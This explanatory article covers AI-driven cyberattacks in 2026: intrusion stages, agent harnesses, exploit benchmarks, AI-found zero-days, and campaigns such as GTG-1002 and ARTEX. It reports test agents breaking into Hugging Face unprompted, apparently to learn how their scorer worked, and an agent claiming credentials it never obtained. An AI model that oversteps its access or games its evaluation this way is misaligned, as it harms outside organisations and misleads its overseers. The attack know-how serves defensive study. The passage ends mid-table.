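# AI-driven cyberattacks by human misuse and by misaligned agents

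## What is an AI-driven cyberattack?

An AI-driven cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, such as finding a weak point, writing the code that exploits it, or carrying out the break-in step by step. A person usually orders the attack, but in 2026, AI systems being tested at large developers also broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to target.

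On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used fewer than 100 Chinese characters to order a group of AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. About three weeks later, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents took. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

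The campaign against the shops was misuse, meaning that a person deliberately directed an AI system to attack. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unsanctioned attack, meaning that the agents attacked a system without any person directing or authorising them to do so. The two have much in common technically, because any attacker must get past the same obstacles to break into a company's network.

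### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker wants the payroll records of Harrow Freight, an invented haulage firm with 150 employees. The firm has a website where customers track their deliveries and an internal server that holds invoices and payroll.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of Harrow's machines can be reached from the internet, what software each one runs, and who works at the firm. Much of this information is in public records, and gathering it doesn't break anything yet. The search turns up one useful fact, that the tracking site runs on software two years out of date.

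The attacker next needs first access. The old software has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program or its configuration. To use it, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method that takes advantage of the flaw. A program can have a vulnerability for years before anyone has an exploit for it. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is a zero-day. If the flaw is public and the maker has fixed it, but Harrow and others have not installed the fix, it is an n-day. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), whereas using an n-day mostly requires a victim who is slow to update. An attacker may also need no software flaw if an employee gives away a password or nobody has changed a device's default password.

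The attacker now controls one web server, but only through an account that can do little more than serve web pages. The next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining higher rights on the same machine, ideally an administrator's. With those rights, the attacker can read files that the web account could not, including credentials (such as passwords and keys) that the tracking site uses to fetch data from the invoice server. The attacker then uses these credentials to get from the web server to the invoice server, which is called lateral movement.

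The last step is theft or damage. The attacker copies the payroll out of the network, deletes it, or, in a ransomware attack, encrypts it and demands payment for the key.

Real intrusions return to earlier stages. An attacker who finds nothing on the second machine starts reconnaissance again from inside the network. Security teams also divide attacks more finely. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, including separate ones for building the attacker's tools, installing them on the victim's machine, and keeping open a channel to control them. MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods, groups them under 14 tactics.

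### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It can explain what is wrong with Harrow's old software and draft a script to test for the flaw, but a person has to run the script and report the result. A harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, takes over that person's part. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee as head of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, divides such a system into four layers: the model, the harness, the environment in which the agent operates, and the external tools it can call.

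The loop can be very simple. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles that a player wins by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. A controller program gave the model a description of the puzzle. The model answered with one command, the controller ran it in the test environment and returned the output, and the model used the output to choose its next command. This repeated until the flag appeared or the model had used 30 commands. The model solved 11 of the puzzles. It often got the details of a command wrong or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed.

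That was in early 2025, and both models and harnesses have improved a lot since. The hacker who attacked the online shops used Cairn, a free, open-source harness that coordinates several agents. According to *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026), the user gives it a target and an objective, and the agents investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. Successful intrusions in that campaign typically took about 23 hours of probing, which requires far more persistence than running 30 commands. Cairn's author has said that it was not meant for attacks, and Fagerland also found many apparently legitimate security tests running on it.

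Comparing attackers makes it easier to see how much the harness matters. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each for risk from 0 to 100. The median account had used the company's models for 16 ATT&CK techniques. The account behind a 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, had used them for 30. It scored 100, although several low-risk accounts had used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the harness, which connected Anthropic's coding agent to existing hacking tools and let it run through one stage after another. The score is Anthropic's own and the comparison relies on a single campaign, but the explanation is plausible because a list of techniques shows what an attacker can do, but not whether a person has to act between one step and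 the next.

Hacking suits this loop unusually well because a real machine responds at once and mostly without ambiguity. A login works or fails, and a command returns data or an error message. By contrast, someone who drafts a business plan may wait a year to learn whether it was any good. An agent attacking Harrow's tracking site would know within a second whether an attempt had worked, and it could fail hundreds of times because it needs only one success.

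The clearest example is an attack that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026 and named JADEPUFFER. An agent got in through an n-day vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved to a database server and created an administrator account for itself. When its first login failed, it was testing two explanations within 12 seconds, and after 31 seconds it had rewritten its code and logged in, according to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*.

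The same attack also had flaws that triggered no error messages. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reports that the agent encrypted the victim's records with a key it never saved, so paying the ransom could not have recovered them, and that the ransom note gave a payment address commonly used as an example in bitcoin documentation. Sysdig allows that the operator may have supplied the address. An agent can use feedback from the machine to correct steps the machine can check, but encryption runs normally whether or not the key is saved, and the machine can't check whether the ransom can be collected.

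Feedback also does not create a way in where none exists. In late October and early November 2026, an agent running on Cairn spent two weeks trying to obtain cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When the company's systems blocked one approach, the agent tried others, but it obtained nothing, although related attacks reportedly obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

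### Uplift

None of these cases alone establishes how much difference the AI made. This difference, called uplift, is what an attacker achieves with AI minus what the same attacker would achieve without it.

The definition of uplift compares what an attacker achieves with AI and without it, but news of an attack covers only the result with AI. Suppose a beginner with ordinary hacking tools breaks into one firm like Harrow in a month, and into four with an agent's help. The uplift is three firms a month. A skilled attacker who breaks into four either way gets no uplift from the same agent. Uplift therefore depends on both the attacker and the AI system, and the condition without AI has to include everything else the attacker could use, such as search engines and the automatic scanners that hackers have had for decades. In the campaign against the online shops, the attacker breached more than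 100 companies in three weeks, but nobody knows how many the same person would have breached in that time with older tools. Researchers can provide the missing comparison through uplift studies, which measure how access to a model changes the performance of human operators.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe three ways AI could increase the danger of cyberattacks. Capability uplift means that more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift means that people who could already attack can launch more attacks, faster. The third, "novel risks from autonomous systems", covers operations in which agents do reconnaissance, deceive victims or break into systems without a human operator.

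Capability uplift increases the number of people who might attack a firm like Harrow, while throughput uplift affects whether the firm is worth attacking. Fagerland estimated that the campaign against the shops used about US$5,000 worth of AI, or some US$50 for each successful break-in. The total comes to roughly US$4 for each site the agents tried. These figures exclude the hacker's own time, but at such prices a haulage firm with 150 employees is no longer too small to notice. Meserole makes the same point about poorly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have thought not worth the effort.

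Operations that need no person are hard to identify, even when an attack is publicised as one. Sysdig presented JADEPUFFER as the first ransomware operation that an AI model had run from start to finish. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, then clarified that a human had still organised the attack, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. People and AI also shared control of GTG-1002. Its operators set the direction, the AI chose what to probe next inside the victims' networks, and a person directed the final download of the stolen data.

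Uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and without it, cannot be calculated for unsanctioned attacks. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to get into Hugging Face, so there is no attacker whose results without AI could serve as the comparison. Uplift therefore measures only misuse, and attacks that an agent starts on its own have to be measured in other ways, such as by how often they happen.

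### Bottlenecks

Even when both conditions are known, help with one stage may make little difference to the attack as a whole. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to attack Harrow: 10 for reconnaissance, 70 to find a way in, 8 for privilege escalation, 10 for lateral movement and 2 to copy the payroll. An AI system that did all the reconnaissance would cut the total to 90 hours, while one that only halved the time needed to find a way in would cut it to 65.

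The difference is larger when the obstacle is skill rather than time. If the stages are independent, the chance of a successful intrusion is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of four stages and a 10% chance at first access would succeed about 6.6% of the time. Perfect reconnaissance would raise that to 7.3%, while raising the chance of first access from 10% to 50% would raise it to 33%.

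Rodriguez and colleagues built their framework around bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that present significant hurdles to the attacker. They identified seven typical kinds of attack from records of incidents, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had collected. Among the seven are phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), ransomware and other malware, and zero-day attacks. To find the costly stages in each, they used detailed timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of every phase. They then chose tests for the AI model aimed at those stages. They would like to track the results much as statisticians track inflation, with a fixed basket of typical attacks and a running estimate of how far AI has lowered the cost of each.

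Advanced attacks have been rare partly because some of their stages are slow, expensive or demand scarce expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main danger as AI making those stages faster, less expensive or less dependent on experts. But in April 2025, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa judged in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that the models of the day were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They based that judgment on a model that failed most of its test puzzles, and it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Their method of identifying which stages were hard before AI has held up better than their conclusion.

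How often attackers use AI for a task doesn't show how much it helps them. In the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% of attackers had used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. These figures don't establish that AI matters most in preparation, because attackers may ask most often for help with things they could have managed anyway. The few who used AI for lateral movement had clearly higher risk scores than the rest.

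The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. For a beginner, it may be the exploit. A skilled criminal who could easily break into Harrow is short of time, and can use ten hours saved on reconnaissance to attack the next victim. When AI removes one bottleneck, another takes its place. A faster agent would not have shortened the human work in JADEPUFFER, for example. The agent could repair a failed login in half a minute, but people had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and supplied the database credentials from an earlier break-in, as Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports.

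## How do AI systems find and exploit software flaws?

An agent searches for a software flaw much as a human researcher does. It reads the program's code, guesses what could go wrong, tests the guess on a running copy of the program and revises it based on the result. Suppose a customer types a delivery number into Harrow Freight's tracking site, which copies the number into a space with room for 20 characters, and the nearby code doesn't check its length. An agent would guess that a longer number would overwrite whatever the program stores next to that space. To test this, it would start its own copy of the software and enter a 500-character number. A crash would support the guess. If the program returned an ordinary error message instead, that would suggest that another part of the program checks the length, and the agent would go back to the code to find the check.

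A crash reveals a flaw, but it gives the attacker only a stopped program. To build an exploit, the agent has to control what the program does instead of crashing, which usually takes many more turns of the same loop. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) traces how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this with a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The agent started with five lines of code that triggered a fault in the version of V8 that developers use for debugging, but only a harmless error in the normal version. It worked out which property of the input mattered and altered it until the normal version read memory outside the permitted area. It then tried to open the secret file directly. When that failed, it gained wider access to the program's memory until it could run a command of its choice. The researchers had turned off several of V8's usual protections,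 and the agent no longer succeeded when these were turned back on.

Automatic checks are important because models produce wrong hypotheses as fluently as right ones. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each hypothesis, a list of 1,000 takes about three months of full-time work. A computer that runs each test and records the crashes might get through the list in a night. Even if 990 of the hypotheses are wrong, the agent can still end up with ten real flaws. Programmers had automatic checks for memory errors long before language models could write code. Sanitizers, extra code built into a program, halt it at its first illegal use of memory. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random or malformed input, also rely on crashes or halts to detect flaws.

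Some flaws never cause a crash. A login page that lets certain users skip a required step still runs normally, and seeing the mistake requires understanding what the programmer intended. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes finding such flaws as a strength of language models, which can compare the rule a developer meant to enforce with the exceptions written into the code. They are still weak at handling the complicated permission systems of large companies. An agent has to devise its own check for this kind of flaw, such as trying to log in without the required step.

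### CyberGym and ExploitGym

Researchers measure these skills on real flaws that software makers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, tests the first part of this work. The agent receives a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. If the fixed version is available, a grader can run the input on both versions. An input that crashes only the old version has very probably triggered the right flaw.

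In June 2025, the best combinations of model and harness succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. That score is now largely out of date. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on CyberGym that Wang and colleagues chose it to write the missing trigger inputs for their own benchmark, although they still checked its work by hand. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader test built from 920 vulnerabilities, in which agents also have to discover the flaw and write a patch.

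ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that crashes the program by triggering the flaw. The 898 tasks consist of 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what every other program may do. The agent can attack its target repeatedly and reset it after a crash. The target holds a flag, a secret string that the agent can reach only by running code with rights it should not have.

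To score, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw rather than an easier one. Another AI agent judges whether it did so by reading the record of the whole attempt. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56.

They gave each model two hours per task with the standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on. These are the results from May 2026:

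| Model | Flags captured | Assigned flaw exploited | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best model exploited the assigned flaw in about 17% of tasks and captured the flag in about 25%. Most of the difference came from agents that switched to a more useful flaw they noticed near the assigned one. A few agents gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for a new one. The official score excludes these cases so that every model faces the same problem, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw gave access. The flag count may be closer to what an attacker could achieve, although models may also have remembered published flaws in the older software.

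The standard defences stopped more than 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. One of these defences places the program's data at random addresses in memory, so that an exploit can't rely on fixed locations. The defences still work against agents, but less reliably than before, since the weaker models never got past them.

An average attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about US$35, or roughly US$260 per working exploit once failed attempts are included. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

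The developers' safety filters were off in all of these runs. When the researchers restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The benchmark also gives the agent an already discovered flaw, allows one attempt per task and leaves out Windows and mobile phones. For reasons like these, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against reading benchmark scores as estimates of how likely real attacks are.

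### Finding zero-days

An agent searching for a zero-day starts without a description of the flaw or an input that triggers it, and may have millions of lines of code to read. Google's Big Sleep agent found a zero-day in the database program SQLite in 2024. In 2025 it found another, which Google said attackers knew about and were about to use, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*.

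The number of flaws found using AI grew much larger in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public at first. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many had been confirmed or patched.

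It did give such figures for a separate search, in which it ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read:

| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
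| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing. They and Anthropic found that 9% of the claims they examined were false alarms and another 28% were real flaws but less serious than the model had estimated. If the unexamined claims are similar, the search had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity, but by May people had confirmed fewer than a third of that number. Some of the 530 reports went out without an assessment because maintainers had asked for them directly.

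The Cloud Security Alliance counts only 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of all severities. The security researcher Bruce Schneier found this suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust figures without the details behind them.

His second objection is the stronger one. The small number of patches after a few weeks doesn't show that the flaws were false, because a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and developers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But the same delay kept outsiders from checking most of the claims. Software makers who examined their own code provide better evidence. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150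 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The fixes are evidence that the flaws were real, but the model may not account for the whole increase, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

AI can also make an old flaw dangerous by reducing the effort needed to exploit it. In October 2026, the makers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The flaws had been in PHP for years. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. In August 2026, the security company Calif built working exploits using both AI and its own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later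 found the flaws independently, also with AI tools.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit was a script for getting past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the campaign.

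Google expressed high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the script, based mainly on the script itself. The script had many explanatory comments like those in tutorials, the tidy layout of a textbook example and a made-up severity score for the flaw. These features make it likely that a model wrote at least much of the script. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it first and then asked a model for the code. The type of flaw fits Google's view, since it was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust and caused no crash that a fuzzer could detect, but people find such mistakes too. Google did not name the model but doubted that it was its own Gemini.

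How much damage the script could have done is also uncertain. It worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password, and the criminals' errors probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

### Turning patches into exploits

An n-day is usually easier to exploit because the maker has already located the flaw. Suppose the company behind Harrow's tracking software discovers the missing length check and publishes an update. Anyone can compare the old and new versions and find a new line that rejects any delivery number longer than 20 characters. An attacker who sees that line can infer that older versions, including the one Harrow's site still runs, accept longer numbers.

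Differential patch analysis means comparing the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update fixed. Security researchers did this by hand long before AI. It takes patience, because an update may contain hundreds of unrelated changes and only a short note such as "improved stability". The attacker must also work out how an outsider could reach the faulty code. An AI agent can read all the changes quickly and test its exploit automatically, since a correct one should work on the old version and fail on the new one. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the agent also has far less to read than when searching for a zero-day.

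In early 2026, attackers were already using AI models to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Google's May report describes APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to do this, though people still ran the process. As of September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

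Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published on 16 November, announced a shift to autonomous attacks. The full report behind the notice described a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers had found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system used several language models, some running on the operator's own machines, to watch popular web applications for updates. It compared the code before and after each patch, identified the likely flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without waiting for a person's approval.

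The server also held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access after a break-in, along with data stolen from victims. Records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some comments in the system's files were in Russian, which hints at who wrote or ran it but does not identify anyone.

These finds show that somebody had built a system to go from a patch to an attack without a person in between, but not how well it worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and did not explicitly link any exploit written by the system to the stolen data. The operator could have stolen that data by other means and kept it on the same server. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, called it the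 first case her team had identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding the flaw to gaining access. The published evidence better fits the narrower description in the same article from Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, who said only that the system was set up to go as far as an attempted break-in.

As with JADEPUFFER, a person still built or installed the system, connected the models and presumably chose the targets. exploit_agent also rediscovered flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed, although Google speaks of vulnerability discovery. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

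### False alarms and broken exploits

The loop fails when nobody runs the test, or when the test measures the wrong thing. Open-source maintainers have received a flood of poor bug reports written with AI, according to Anthropic. Such a report can convincingly describe a flaw in code that works correctly, and a volunteer may need an afternoon to disprove what the sender produced in a minute. This is partly why Anthropic has people reproduce a finding before it reports it, unless the maintainers ask for unchecked findings. By 22 May it had sent 1,129 of these.

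A real flaw may still be useless to an attacker. The faulty code may run only in a debugging version, or other protections may prevent an attacker from using the resulting crash to reach anything valuable. ExploitGym contains some such flaws, though nobody knows how many, because most of its tasks have no known exploit. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, which saved money but may have made them miss flaws they could have exploited. A more persistent agent, however, can spend hours on a task that has no solution.

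After patches for the two PHP flaws came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work and that AI had probably written, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. A model can write a plausible script from a patch in moments, but someone has to run the script against a vulnerable server to learn whether it works. The people who posted the exploits had evidently not done this, so security teams had to test them while also finding and updating their own servers.

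The danger was real, since Calif had built exploits that worked, but the broken demonstrations make attack counts hard to interpret. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw millions of attempts within about a day, and Amazon said that attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. However, the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack by 24 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded one attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system.

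## How do human attackers use AI agents to carry out an intrusion?

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to only one machine, such as Harrow Freight's web server. A single agent can attempt the remaining stages in one long loop, but it does one thing at a time. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so after a few days the agent may lose track of what it found on the first day. Attackers have therefore turned to multi-agent frameworks, which are harnesses that divide the work among several agents.

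Developers wrote many of these frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company has someone break into its own systems to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The software cannot check whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, so it works equally well for a criminal.

Suppose an attacker types one sentence into such a framework, giving it the address of Harrow's website and the objective of copying the payroll. A planner, itself an agent, breaks the objective into tasks and hands each one to a worker agent, which needs only the details of that task. One worker lists the machines it can reach from the internet. Another examines the tracking site, and a third searches public code collections for passwords that Harrow's programmers left there by mistake. Each worker writes its findings into a shared memory. The third worker finds an old password that doesn't work on the tracking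 site. The planner sees in the shared memory that the first worker has found a login page for remote staff and, without further input from the attacker, sends a fourth worker to try the password there.

Attackers used the ARTEX framework in several large campaigns in autumn 2026. Its main agent hands tasks to planners and workers, which record what they learn in a shared graph, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX contains no model of its own. The operator connects one, and ARTEX gives it tools such as a command shell for running programs, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains. An operator can therefore switch to a cheaper or more capable model without changing the framework.

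Cairn, the harness behind the attacks on online shops, also coordinates several agents. HexStrike AI connects models to more than 150 existing security tools. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* discusses PentAGI and six similar tools, which make it easier to find and exploit flaws. In CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, the model runs on the attacker's server. The program on the victim's machine contains no AI and only carries out the commands it receives.

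### Where a person still decides

The security company Kaspersky documented an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that used the AI agent CyberStrikeAI. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine in two minutes, and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected credentials and copied a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled the network's main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent. The steps with published times total only about six hours, so the agent may have spent most of those days waiting for human input.

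People also supply things that an agent could not find for itself. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the body's mail server, containing login keys that nobody seems to have changed since. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes, where it found settings for connecting to the internal network from outside. It then got into the network with another key from the operator, who said it came from a 2024 leak. The agent worked out for itself how to use the keys and settings together.

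Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an agent on a DeepSeek model and sent it orders over Telegram. The agent looked for targets, collected exploit tools and launched attacks without further help. However, the confirmed damage came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand.

### GTG-1002

The first well-known campaign of this kind was GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in a report that November. Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

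Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines.

A person can remain in control even when agents do most of the work. Suppose an attack on Harrow takes 1,000 commands and agents issue 900 of them. The agents have done 90% of the work, but if the operator must approve the exploit, the move to the invoice server and the download, none of those steps can happen without a person. Anthropic's percentage would be the same whether the operator approves everything within seconds, which adds little to the attack, or often redirects the agents, which may determine whether it succeeds.

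The operators also had to check the agents' results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Such errors are especially troublesome when agents share memory, because a planner that reads about an invented password will send workers to use it. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

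Invented results also make it harder to investigate attacks afterwards. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon recorded agents attacking its decoy systems. It believed, with moderate confidence, that the agents were running on ARTEX. Some of them stole keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the keys to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). An agent's report that it has broken into a company is weak evidence unless the company's own records confirm it.

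Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for giving outsiders little to verify. Its report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file names that other companies can search for in their own records. Readers also could not recalculate the 80 to 90% figure, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its model was capable.

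Much of this criticism is fair. Victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but Anthropic could have published technical traces without naming them. Security companies have since documented other attacks in which agents carried out most of the steps under a person's direction, and CrowdStrike published indicators for one of them. These cases make Anthropic's general account more believable, but they cannot confirm its percentage or the number of successful intrusions in 2025.

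### ARTEX

GTG-1002's operators built their own harness, but attackers can also download a ready-made one. In 2025, attackers claimed on underground forums to have used HexStrike AI against newly published flaws, according to iTnews. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published another harness, ARTEX, on GitHub. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November. The developer took it down on 8 October because of the abuse, saying it was only meant for authorised tests, but other people had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that modified versions and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, remain available.

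By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes copies on private networks. ARTEX's users include experienced state groups. Microsoft has named six groups that use it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies before ARTEX existed.

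Attackers have connected ARTEX to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. In the copies the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to their balance of capability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards against such use. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind GTG-1002, but no provider can ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

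The FBI also reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These are the fastest cases, so they don't show how long a typical attack takes or how many fail. Defenders have very little time to respond to an attack this fast. If one began at two in the morning, the attacker could have administrator rights before anyone at Harrow arrived at work.

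According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The attacks on South Korean banks in September and October fit this description. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker got into one bank through a service where loan brokers check the progress of applications, and into another through a system that employees use for mobile work. The FBI said the attacker stole data on about 67,000 people. By 7 October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports as targets, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), but it isn't clear that the same person attacked them all.

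CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based this on prompts in Chinese and on the use of ARTEX, which a Chinese developer wrote but anyone can download. The attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its use doesn't establish how much Anthropic's model contributed.

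### The ConnectWise compromise

The best-known attack with ARTEX shows how much a campaign's reported size depends on what people count. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. Its Cloud Backup service has standing permission to enter its customers' tenants, the separate areas that organisations each have in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026, an attacker obtained the credentials of several ConnectWise applications and used them to sign in to customers' tenants. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

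The published figures come from Microsoft and from the security company Huntress, as Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports:

| What the companies counted | Tenants |
|---|---|
| Attackers tried to sign in (Microsoft) | more than 2,250 |
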